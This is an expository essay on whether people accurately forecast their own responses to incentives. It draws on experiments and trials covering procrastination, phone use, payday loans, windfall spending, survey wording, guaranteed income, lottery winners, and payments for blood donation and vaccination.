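Present bias is hard to measure from gym attendance because a forecast can fail for many other reasons, such as a heavy week of coursework. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, had more control. Over seven weeks, 100 people chose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on a later date. They chose 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks when the work was immediate, and Augenblick and Rabin estimated a β of 0.83. People's forecasts of their immediate choices indicated that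 a typical participant was largely unaware of this bias, understanding at most 24 percent of it. That puts β̂, the β people believed they had, at 0.96 or more.

An error of about 10 percent is much smaller than the errors in the gym forecasts. The laboratory participants had done the same task before, at similar wages and on a fixed schedule, while most of the Berkeley participants had little experience of going to a gym. If this explains the difference, present bias alone causes modest mistakes in familiar conditions, and the larger ones come from imagining an unfamiliar activity.

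Fedyk asked whether people see in others what they miss in themselves. On the first day of an accounting course at the University of San Francisco, 57 students learned that they had to choose a company to analyse and email their choice to the instructor by 2 April 2016. Those who asked first got the company they wanted. Some students then forecast when they would send the email, some forecast when their classmates would, and some forecast both.

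| | Average number of days before the deadline |
|---|---|
| Forecast for oneself | 22 |
| Forecast for classmates | 9 |
| Actual | 7 |

About a quarter of the students missed the deadline by a few days. Answering both questions instead of one made no difference, so thinking about their classmates did not lead students to lower their forecasts for themselves. Among those who answered both, 58 percent expected to send the email earlier than their classmates and 12 percent expected to send it later.

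Fedyk then ran a four-week laboratory experiment at Harvard in which people chose how many rounds of identifying characters on a screen to do at different wages. They chose about 3.3 fewer rounds when the work was immediate than when they decided in advance. They predicted virtually none of this drop in their own choices. For other people, they predicted a drop of about 1.4 rounds, about two-fifths of the actual one.

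These results fit Epley and Dunning's account, in which people judge others by base rates and themselves by their intentions. Fedyk's participants still underestimated present bias in other people, and their forecasts about classmates may have been accurate partly because students have watched one another procrastinate for years. But someone who says "I would not put it off, so people do not put things off" is relying on a forecast of their own behaviour, which is less accurate than the forecast they could make about other people directly.

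### Phone use and the size of a response

People have also accurately forecast their response to an incentive. In the spring of 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements that did not mention phones. Each participant installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers randomly chose a quarter of the participants to receive a bonus three weeks later. It paid $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over a three-week period, up to $150. Before anyone knew who would receive the bonus, all the participants forecast how much it would reduce their use.

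Participants forecast that a bonus for using their phones less would reduce their use by an average of 52 minutes a day, and it reduced use by 56 minutes, or 39 percent. People who received no bonus used their phones for 6.1 minutes a day more than they had forecast, or about 4 percent. They underestimated their use in repeated surveys, even though it hardly changed and Allcott and colleagues told them their recent average before each forecast.

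People who misjudge their phone use by a small, constant amount can still correctly forecast how much a bonus will change it. In a simplified version of the phone study's model, which leaves out habits, a person uses the apps until another minute is no longer worth it. Temptation adds γ to what an hour of use seems worth at that moment, and the bonus subtracts *p*, the payment they would lose. The person's use is then (*a* − *p* + γ)/*k*, where *a* is what the first hour is worth without temptation and *k* is how fast that value falls. The forecast replaces γ with γ̃, the temptation the person expects to feel, so it is too low by (γ − γ̃)/*k*, whatever the size of the bonus. For example, if someone forecasts 144 minutes without a bonus and spends 150, then with a bonus that cuts use by 56 minutes they will forecast 88 and spend 94.

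In the worker's model, by contrast, present bias multiplies the pay, so the error grows with the pay rate. Whether misjudging oneself distorts a forecast about incentives therefore depends on how the temptation combines with the incentive, which a person is unlikely to discover by introspection.

The phone users also behaved as though they knew they needed help. Allcott and colleagues let some participants set daily limits on each app, which took effect the next day. Having this option reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day. Although nobody paid participants to set limits, 78 percent still had limits in the last weeks of the study that would have restricted their earlier use. Participants gave up an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks. This is better evidence of self-knowledge than signing an unfamiliar contract once, because people kept the limits for weeks after learning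 what they were like.

### Learning from experience

Phone users have years of experience of failing to put their phones down, and such experience may make forecasts more accurate. This can be tested with payday loans, which are small, high-interest loans due on the borrower's next payday. Many borrowers then need another loan. J-PAL's *Understanding Borrowers' Decisions* describes a study of 1,205 borrowers at 41 lending centres in Indiana. *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (Allcott, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in this study, the least experienced quarter of borrowers underestimated how likely they were to borrow again, while the rest forecast it correctly on average.

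Experienced borrowers may have forecast accurately because they learned from earlier loans, or because they differed from other borrowers from the start. For instance, someone who expects to borrow repeatedly, and does, ends up with a long record and an accurate forecast without having learned anything. Forecasts can also be right on average even when individuals err in both directions. Still, borrowers were willing to pay a considerable premium for an incentive to avoid borrowing again, and Allcott and colleagues infer from this that the borrowers knew they would be tempted.

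Experience helped less in gig work, in which people take on short jobs and choose their own hours. *Income Prediction Bias in the Gig Economy* (Howard, Hardisty and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies of ride-hailing drivers, food couriers and people doing paid tasks online, in which workers earned less than they had forecast. They accurately predicted their hourly pay, over which they had little control, but overestimated how many hours they would choose to work.

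Workers who had been doing the job for longer were no more accurate. Prompting people to consider their average past earnings while forecasting reduced the error, but asking them to think of reasons why the coming weeks might be unusual did not. Howard and colleagues suggest that people otherwise forecast from their plans, which leave out events like a sick child or a broken car, while an average of past weeks includes them. The phone users, who were close to right, had just seen a figure for their own recent use. Experience therefore seems to help mainly when people consult it, so someone who answers a question about incentives by picturing their intentions may not benefit from even long and relevant experience.

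### Assuming that one's present state will last

People also misjudge the future because they assume they will keep feeling as they do now. Economists call this projection bias. Busse and others, cited by Allcott and colleagues, found that people are more likely to buy a convertible on a sunny day. Unlike present bias, which makes people give in to a temptation they had planned to resist, projection bias makes the plan itself mistaken, because people base it on their present mood.

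In Augenblick and Rabin's experiment, people wanted 4 to 12 percent fewer tasks when they decided how much work to do just after finishing some tasks than when they decided before starting. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch found that forecasters made the same kind of mistake about other people's tiredness.

The effect is larger when an incentive changes what people like. For about two months after the payments ended, the people at Berkeley who had earned the $100 went to the gym 0.19 times a week more than the others, which roughly doubled their attendance. Both groups lowered their forecasts during the month, perhaps because the start of a semester makes people optimistic about their free time, but the paid group lowered theirs by 0.42 fewer visits a week. Acland and Levy infer that the paid group had discovered a habit they had not foreseen.

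An earlier version of the paper estimates the size of the mistake. In the standard model, people expect only a share 1 − α of the change in their tastes, so an α of 0 means perfect foresight and an α of 1 means none. The habit made a visit worth about $2.60 more to participants, but they had forecast a gain of only about 16 cents, which makes α about 0.94.

Other explanations are possible. Some participants may have made friends at the gym, found it less unpleasant than they had feared, or doubted they would manage eight visits. In each case they would still have failed to foresee how the incentive would affect them. The difference between the groups had mostly disappeared after the four-week winter break, so the habit did not last.

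Phone users predicted fairly closely how the bonus would change their later habits. After it ended, those who had received it used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others for three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that. Yet they barely acted on this knowledge beforehand. Someone who knows that using the apps today makes them harder to resist tomorrow should start cutting back before a bonus begins. In the three weeks between the announcement and the bonus, people cut back by about 5 minutes a day, about 12 percent of what the model predicts for someone who takes habits fully into account. Most of this reduction came soon after the announcement, which is too early for people preparing for the bonus.

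People who say "I would keep working" under a basic income make that prediction while they have the habit of working. If that habit fades as the gym habit did, they would face a different choice after a year of shorter hours. Nobody has measured this for a permanent basic income, and a habit built over a lifetime of work may well last longer than one built over a month of exercise.

### One choice ahead

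All of these mistakes involve temptation, fatigue or changing tastes. *Noisy Foresight* (Chakraborty and Kendall, 2022) tested whether people can foresee their own choices when none of these plays a part. Participants started with a dollar and decided how much of it to leave in a risky project. They then learned how the project had done and decided whether to withdraw.

Suppose, using invented figures, that each dollar in a failing project is worth 50 cents if the person withdraws and 10 cents if they stay. Withdrawing would be the better choice whether staying was worth 10 cents or 2, so that difference should not affect how much they invest at the start. According to the University of Miami's *Why people struggle to predict their own future decisions*, about 60 percent of participants changed their investment in response to this kind of irrelevant number. Yet when they later had to decide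 whether to withdraw, almost all of them chose correctly. They repeated this pattern for more than 20 rounds and hardly learned from it.

In the best-fitting model, people act as if their future self might make a mistake, and they give too little weight to outcomes they have not yet experienced. Together these two assumptions accounted for the behaviour of about 90 percent of participants. People in this experiment underrated themselves, whereas the gym-goers and the students with a deadline overrated themselves. The evidence that they underrated themselves comes from how much they invested, not from a forecast they stated, so some of them might have given the right answer if a researcher had asked what they would do next.

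Many responses to incentives take more than one step. A shop assistant considering a job paid by commission may picture a run of bad months and decide against it, although they would in fact leave after the second bad month. If asked whether higher commission would attract them, they would say no, because they had not foreseen that they would quit.

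## What people said and did when money or prices changed

The self-forecasting experiments paid people small sums for a few weeks of exercise, tedious work or time away from their phones. Governments change incentives on a much larger scale, and economists have studied one such change, the one-off payment to households, especially closely. To estimate the marginal propensity to consume, the share of extra money that people spend, they can either ask people how much they would spend or examine what they spent. In 1942 Milton Friedman and the statistician W. Allen Wallis wrote that answers to questions about imagined choices "are valueless because the subject cannot know how he would react" (quoted by Parker and Souleles (2017) in *Reported Effects vs. Revealed-Preference Estimates*).

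### Imagined windfalls and other people's spending

Colarieti, Mei and Stantcheva (2024) tested such answers in *The How and Why of Household Reactions to Income Shocks* by asking a new sample of Americans to imagine situations that other economists had studied in real life. One earlier study had followed households' accounts through several tax seasons, so Colarieti and colleagues asked people who had received tax refunds to imagine that $2,500 was on its way, and to say how much more they would spend in the 30 days before it came and the 60 days after. Others imagined owing $1,500. People with mortgages imagined their monthly payments falling by half for at least a year, and people with jobs imagined losing their jobs and about 30 percent of their pay.

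The average answers were close to the responses that the earlier studies had measured. Colarieti and colleagues attribute this to familiarity. Most households have already thought about what to do with a refund or an unexpected $1,000 bill, but most haven't thought about rare events such as winning a jackpot. This explanation fits the nurse who can predict next Tuesday's shift. It also limits how far the results apply to a permanent basic income, which resembles the jackpot more than the refund.

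The respondents and the people in the earlier studies were different, so the comparison can show only that averages agree. Individual errors in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

In one exercise, Colarieti and colleagues asked people how much of their first Covid payment from the American government they had spent within three months. The average answer was about half, and studies of bank and card records had found about the same.

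### Reports from people who already had the money

People's reports about a past payment should be more accurate than their predictions about a future one. Someone who has received a cheque knows what they did with it and only has to imagine what they would have done without it. That situation is familiar, because they get no cheque in most months.

Parker and Souleles tested such reports using the payments that the American government made to about 130 million taxpayers in 2008. Single people received up to $600 and couples up to $1,200, plus $300 for each child. The last two digits of a person's Social Security number determined which week the money arrived, so the order was random. Comparing households that had the money with similar households still waiting for it shows how much extra spending it caused.

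They did this with two groups of households. About 4,300 took part in a government interview survey that covers nearly all spending. Another 19,000 belonged to a market research panel and scanned the barcodes of their groceries and household goods. Both groups also said whether the payment had led them mostly to spend more, save more or pay off debt.

| Measured extra spending | Said they mostly spent it | Said they mostly saved it or paid off debt |
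|---|---|---|
| Household goods, in the month after payment (scanner panel) | $76 | $31 |
| All goods and services, over three months, as a share of the payment (interview survey) | 122% | 53% |

A household can spend more than the payment if, for example, it uses the money as the deposit on a car, because the survey counts the car's full price. The figures for all spending are imprecise, with standard errors of around 40 points. Still, in both samples the people who said they had mostly spent the money had spent roughly twice as much as the others. But people who said they had mostly saved it or paid off debt had also spent a good deal of it, so their answers did not mean that the payment had no effect on their spending.

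The two methods also gave similar averages. In the interview survey, people's reports implied that they spent 40 to 58 percent of the payment, and their recorded purchases implied 57 to 67 percent. In the scanner panel, the ranges were 27 to 50 percent from reports and 33 to 48 percent from purchases. The ranges are wide because Parker and Souleles had to assume how much people meant by "mostly spend", and had to multiply the scanned purchases by about nine because groceries are a small part of a household's budget.

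The reports did not show one difference that economic theory predicts. Households without two months' income in reserve spent 7.5 percent of the payment on scanned goods in the first month, compared with 2.1 percent for households with that reserve. Yet the two groups reported spending almost the same share of it on everything, 48 and 51 percent. The reports may be right if the households with reserves spent their money on things the panel did not scan, such as holidays. The interview survey showed no clear difference in total spending between the groups. Parker and Souleles also suggest that people describe their spending relative to their own habits. Someone who normally spends money the day it arrives may feel that they "mostly saved" a payment that lasted three weeks.

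### What workers planned and what they reported

In 2011 the American government cut the payroll tax from 6.2 to 4.2 percent of wages, which gave a household earning $50,000 about $1,000 over the year. Graziani, van der Klaauw and Zafar (2013), in *A Boost in the Paycheck*, asked workers early that year what they intended to do with the extra money, and asked them in December what they had done with it. On average, the workers intended to spend 13.7 percent of it and later reported spending 35.9 percent.

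| Intention in early 2011 | Said in December that they had mostly spent the money |
|---|---|
| Mostly spend it | 71% |
| Mostly save it | 52% |
| Mostly pay off debt | 19% |

Workers who planned to spend the money from their payroll tax cut were the most likely to do so, so people's intentions were informative. But most workers planned to do something else with it, and so many of them spent it anyway that average spending was more than two and a half times what they had planned. The sample was small, about 200 workers according to the Tax Policy Center's *Payroll Tax Cuts May Boost the Economy More than You Think*.

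Present bias, which often leads people who mean to save to spend instead, did not account for the change. Graziani and colleagues had measured it for each worker in a task with real payments. Unexpected changes in earnings or in the local economy explained at most a fifth of the change. Graziani and colleagues think people put the money into different mental accounts at different times. Early in the year, a worker asked about the tax cut may have thought of $1,000, a sum worth saving. The money then came as about $42 in each of two monthly pay packets, which felt like ordinary income. If so, the workers knew their own habits well enough but imagined the wrong situation.

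*Follow the money not the cash* (Karlan, Osman and Zinman, 2016) compared small-business borrowers' accounts of how they had used a loan with the results of an experiment that randomly decided who received credit. The experiment implied that essentially all of the borrowers' extra spending went into stock for their businesses. The borrowers' own accounts differed, partly because some had reasons to mislead the researchers, and partly because people probably described what they had physically done with the cash. If a shopkeeper buys a school uniform with the loan, and then buys stock with the day's takings that would otherwise have paid for the uniform, she can truthfully say that the loan bought a uniform, even though its effect was to increase her stock.

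American workers could have made the same mistake by remembering everything they bought with the larger pay packet, including things they would have bought anyway. However, Sakellaris's *The Marginal Propensity to Consume in a Depressed Economy* found that, after a tax lottery in Greece, administrative records and households' own answers gave similar estimates for the same sample. People spent between 48 and 59 percent of an unexpected gain.

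### How often people say "I would not change"

How a researcher phrases a question can matter more than the size of the payment. In 2022, Crossley, Fisher and colleagues asked about 2,500 people in a nationally representative British panel to imagine receiving £500 or £2,500 (*Eliciting the Marginal Propensity to Consume in Surveys*, 2026). Half answered a direct question about how much of it they would spend over the next three or twelve months. The other half first said whether they would spend more, the same or less than they would have without the money, and only those who chose "more" or "less" then gave an amount.

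| Payment and period | Average share spent, direct question | Average share spent, with filter | Would spend more, direct question | Would spend more, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £500, 3 months | 66% | 13% | 80% | 17% |
| £500, 12 months | 79% | 12% | 87% | 14% |
| £2,500, 3 months | 51% | 12% | 85% | 25% |
| £2,500, 12 months | 68% | 11% | 86% | 16% |

People were randomly assigned a question, so the wording caused the difference. Among those who said they would spend something extra, the average amounts were fairly similar. But for £500 over three months, the share who said they would not change their spending at all was one in five with the direct question and about five in six with the filter. Someone who says after a moment's introspection that extra money would make no difference may be responding largely to the form of the question.

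The direct question seems to lead people to count purchases they would have made anyway. Someone asked how much of £500 they would spend may answer "all of it" because they were already going to buy a washing machine. The filter question is about the difference the money makes, which is what economists want to know. But "the same" is an easy answer to it, and someone who would eat out twice more in three months might reasonably choose it.

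Crossley and colleagues prefer the filter. They also estimated the marginal propensity to consume from how British households' food spending moved with their incomes between 2013 and 2020, and got 3 to 7 percent, much closer to the filtered answers. Some economists think this method gives estimates that are too low. Crossley and colleagues also cite a re-analysis of the 2008 American payments, which found that people spent 8 to 11 percent on non-durable goods within three months, and 25 to 37 percent on goods of all kinds. The filtered answers, 12 or 13 percent for all spending, are below the 25 to 37 percent range, and the direct answers are well above it. The truth may well lie between the two kinds of answer, though the countries and payments differ.

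The wording also affects which people seem to respond. With the direct question, people who could cover their living expenses for less than three months said they would spend about 20 percentage points more of the money than people who could cover them for over six months. With the filter, there was no such difference. This makes agreement between surveys and behaviour harder to interpret, because a researcher who can choose between two reasonable questions may find that one of them matches. Colarieti and colleagues asked respondents to divide $1,000 between spending, debt and savings, quarter by quarter, counting only additional spending. On average, respondents said they would spend 16 percent in the first quarter, close to the British filtered answers, and 42 percent over a year, between the filtered and direct answers.

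### Checking answers against the same people's bank records

The most direct test so far of individual predictions about windfalls comes from Japan. For *The Reality of Consumption* (Ueda 2024), Mizuho Bank emailed a survey to 200,000 customers in February 2024, and 2,626 replied. One question asked how much they would increase their spending that month if the government gave them 100,000 yen, then about $670. The government had paid that sum for every resident in the summer of 2020, and about half of the respondents had received the money in their Mizuho accounts. Overwhelmed local offices had sent it out at nearly random times, so Ueda could estimate how much more money left people's accounts because of the payment.

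In Ueda's model, the extra outflow for each yen received is γ + δ*m*, where *m* is the share that the person said they would spend. If everyone had predicted correctly, γ would be 0 and δ would be 1, so someone who said 30 percent would spend 30 percent. In the week of receipt, δ was 0.14 with a standard error of 0.18, indistinguishable from zero. The question asked about a whole month, so the sum of the estimates of δ for the first four weeks is a fairer test, and it is about 0.01.

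Respondents said they would spend 20 percent of the payment on average, and more than half said they would spend nothing extra. But outflows from their accounts rose by 27 percent of the payment in the first week and by 50 percent over three weeks. Some of that money may have gone into other accounts, so the gap may overstate how far people misjudged their own spending.

Ueda's study has weaknesses that could hide a real relation between stated and actual spending. Only 1.3 percent of the customers replied, and Ueda compared their answers with their spending after a payment made four years earlier, during a pandemic. Ueda partly dealt with the delay by repeating the test on winter bonuses paid around the time of the survey. Spending rose after a bonus, but again the stated shares did not predict whose spending rose most. A simple marker in the bank's data for customers short of ready money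 predicted spending somewhat better. In 2020 those customers spent about 24 percentage points more of the payment than others in the first week and 19 points more in the second, although the first-week difference could be due to chance.

A survey can get the average right when individual errors cancel, even if what each person says has little relation to what they do. Suppose four households each receive £1,000. Two say they will spend £600 of it, and two say £200. In each pair, one household then spends £600 and the other £200. The survey correctly predicts average spending of £400, but the households that said they would spend more spend no more, on average, than the other two.

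| Household | Said it would spend | Spent |
|---|---|---|
| A | £0 | £300 |
| B | £100 | £500 |
| C | £500 | £100 |
| D | £1,000 | £700 |
| Average | £400 | £400 |

The average prediction was exactly right, but every household was wrong about its own spending by at least £300. When one household said it would spend £100 more than another, it spent only about £26 more on average, so the equivalent of δ is 0.26.

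The same thing happens whenever people's answers contain errors that are unrelated to their true behaviour and average zero. If *V* is the variance of the true shares and *E* is the variance of the errors, then δ = *V*/(*V* + *E*). In Ueda's survey, the standard deviation of the answers was 0.29. If the standard deviation of the true shares was 0.15, δ would be 0.15²/0.29², or about 0.27. Ueda's data would be too imprecise to distinguish that δ from zero, even though the average answer would equal the average true share.

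The results of all these studies could therefore be consistent. A good survey can help a finance ministry estimate the total effect of a payment, unless people's errors all run in the same direction, as they did in 2011. Someone who asks only themselves gets a single answer of the kind shown in the middle column of the table.

### A guaranteed income for three years

Spending a windfall is easier to imagine than living on one. The trial by Vivalt and colleagues comes closest to testing what people say about a basic income. It took place in urban and rural counties around Dallas and Chicago. The 3,000 participants were between 21 and 40 years old and had household incomes of no more than three times the federal poverty level. A randomly chosen 1,000 received $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month. The larger payment raised the average recipient's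 household income by 40 percent.

Besides surveys, which over 95 percent of participants completed, Vivalt and colleagues used the earnings that employers report to state unemployment insurance offices and a phone app on which participants recorded how they had spent the day. They therefore did not have to rely on what people remembered.

- The share of recipients in the labour force, meaning people who had a job or were looking for one, was 4.1 percentage points lower than in the comparison group.
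- Recipients worked one to two hours a week less, and their partners cut their hours by about as much.
- Leaving out the payments themselves, recipients' incomes were about $1,800 a year lower, and the gap grew during the trial.
- Recipients used most of the time they gained for leisure. They did not find better jobs, and there was no clear increase in the share who started a business or earned a degree.

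Average hours could have fallen without most recipients working a little less. If the 4.1 percent who dropped out of the labour force would otherwise have worked 35 hours a week, their absence alone would lower the average by 1.4 hours. Many recipients may not have changed their hours, and could have truthfully said so.

In the 2018 survey, 12 percent of respondents said they would stop working if they received $13,000 a year. That is about three times the trial's effect of 4.1 percentage points, so people's statements about themselves did not understate the response here. If everyone knew their own chances of stopping work, those answers would imply that at least 6 percent would stop, which is still more than the trial found. However, the survey and trial figures differ in several other ways.

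The most important difference is probably duration. A 30-year-old who gives up a job because of a three-year payment has to find another when the payment ends, while someone with an income for life does not. A permanent income should therefore make more people stop working, but its effect would have to be about three times the trial's to match the 12 percent. The participants were also younger and poorer than Americans in general. The payment was a large part of their income, which would make the effect bigger, but the trial included nobody near retirement, and people in poor health who are close to a pension may be among the most likely to stop.

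The two figures also measure different things, because the survey asked whether people would stop working and the trial measured a net change. If the money had led 7 percent of recipients to leave the labour force and 3 percent to join it, perhaps because they could now pay for childcare, the trial would have shown a fall of 4 points. Survey respondents answered only for themselves, whereas the trial found that their partners would probably work less too. The evidence suggests that respondents were neither hiding nor unaware of a large wish to stop working, but it can't show that 12 percent was the right number.

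### Lottery winners

A large lottery prize can come closer to a permanent income because it lasts for many years. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) studied winners in Sweden, where the tax authorities record everyone's earnings. They compared players with the same number of tickets, among whom chance alone decided who won and how much. Winners almost immediately began earning less than they would have otherwise, by about 1 percent of the prize a year, or roughly 10,000 kronor a year for a prize of a million. The reduction lasted for many years.

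Cesarini and colleagues estimated from these data that each extra dollar of unearned income lowers a 20-year-old's lifetime earnings by about 17 cents and a 60-year-old's by about 4 cents. In the American trial, recipients' incomes fell by about 16 cents for each dollar they received. The first calculation covers a lifetime and the second covers three years, but both suggest a moderate response.

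Nancy Morse and Robert Weiss (1955) asked about 400 employed American men whether they would keep working if they inherited enough to live on comfortably, and 80 percent said yes. In a 2013 Gallup poll, 68 percent of American workers said they would keep working after winning $10 million. In a survey of Swedish lottery winners by Bengt Furåker and Anna Hedenus (2009), about one in eight had stopped working altogether, and about six in ten had kept working exactly as before. The rest had mostly taken unpaid leave or cut their hours.

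This comparison is weak evidence that people overestimate how readily they would stop working, because most of the Swedish winners had won far less than $10 million, and many could not have lived on the prize for the rest of their lives. They also reported their own behaviour, and winners who were proud of what they had done may have been more willing to reply. The earnings records do not have that problem, but nobody asked those winners for a prediction beforehand.

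Vivalt and colleagues also doubt that lottery players resemble the people who would receive a guaranteed income, because players may have higher incomes and be more willing to take risks. They add that Sweden's policies differ greatly from America's. A Swede who stops working keeps their health care, for example, while many Americans get theirs through an employer.

Lottery records also show that responses change over time. Fagereng, Holm and Natvik (2021), in *MPC Heterogeneity and Household Balance Sheets*, found that Norwegian winners' spending peaked in the year they won and took up to five years to return to normal. People asked about the next three months describe only the beginning of such a response. In the guaranteed-income trial, by contrast, the effect on earnings grew over time, so someone who correctly imagined the first few months would have underestimated the effect in the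 third year.

### Payment for giving blood

Most people are comfortable saying they would spend a tax refund, but fewer like to say that money would affect whether they do something kind. Students in Miller and Ratner's study thought that $15 would have only a small effect on their own willingness to give blood but a large effect on other people's. Trials with real donors have since tested whether payment has any effect.

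In a 2013 article in *Science*, Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reviewed field studies that counted actual blood donations. Of the 19 kinds of reward studied, including T-shirts, gift cards and time off work, 18 increased donations. In their own trial with the American Red Cross, offering people a gift card made them more likely to give blood, and cards of higher value had a larger effect. Their earlier work had found that many of the extra donors at a blood drive with a reward would otherwise have given at a nearby drive without one, so the total amount of blood collected rose by less than the increase at the drive with the reward.

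A reward can greatly increase donations while affecting few people, so these results do not show that people who said "money would not affect me" were wrong. Suppose 1 in 100 people invited to give blood do so, and a gift card raises this to 1.5 in 100. Donations go up by half, but 99.5 percent of the people invited behave as they would have without the card. A survey of a few hundred of them would include only one or two whom the card had persuaded.

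The kind of reward matters too. Lacetera and Macis (2010) asked 467 blood donors in an Italian town how they would react to a reward, and varied the reward. A substantial share said they would stop giving blood if they received €10 in cash, but donors did not object to a voucher worth €10. Most of the field studies offered vouchers or goods, so their results do not contradict what these donors said about cash.

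An experiment in Sweden suggests that cash puts some people off. Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson (2008) invited 262 students to take the health examination that new blood donors need. Among the women, 52 percent agreed when there was no payment and 30 percent agreed when they were offered 50 kronor, about $7. When they could pass the money on to a charity, 53 percent agreed. The payment had no significant effect on men. The study was small and covered only a first step towards donating, by people who had not given blood before, whereas the Italians were regular donors. Even so, "I would do it less if you paid me" could have been an accurate prediction here.

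### Payment for vaccination

During the Covid pandemic, governments needed to know quickly whether payments would persuade people to be vaccinated. In an online experiment reported in "Money is not everything" (2021), Philipp Sprengholz and colleagues told about 1,300 people in Germany about various possible payments for being vaccinated. None of the payments made people more willing to get the vaccine.

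In the same year, Pol Campos-Mercade and colleagues ran a trial with real payments in Sweden, with 8,286 participants aged 18 to 49. They offered some of them 200 kronor, about $24, to get vaccinated within 30 days of becoming eligible. According to official records, the offer raised the vaccination rate by 4.2 percentage points, from 71.6 percent. If the money put nobody off, it changed the behaviour of about one in seven of those who would otherwise have gone unvaccinated. Everyone else, including those who would have been vaccinated anyway, could have truthfully told an interviewer that $24 would not change their decision.

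The trial also tested messages encouraging vaccination, such as one that asked people to think about whom they would protect. Some of these messages increased the share of people who said they intended to get vaccinated, but their effects on actual vaccination were small and not statistically significant. Judged by stated intentions, the messages would have seemed more effective than the money.

The German and Swedish results come from different countries and different stages of the pandemic, so they don't prove that the Germans misjudged themselves. A trial in California shows how much the population matters. In mid-2021, Tom Chang, Mireille Jacobson and colleagues offered $10 or $50 to members of a Medicaid health plan who were still unvaccinated months after the vaccine had become widely available. Neither payment raised the vaccination rate, and the trial, with 2,701 people, was large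 enough to rule out even fairly small effects. By then, anyone whom a modest payment could have persuaded may already have been vaccinated for other reasons, and those who remained were probably far from willing. If they had said beforehand that $50 would not change their minds, they would have been right, but a government that used their answers to predict how people would respond a few months earlier, or in Sweden, would have been wrong.
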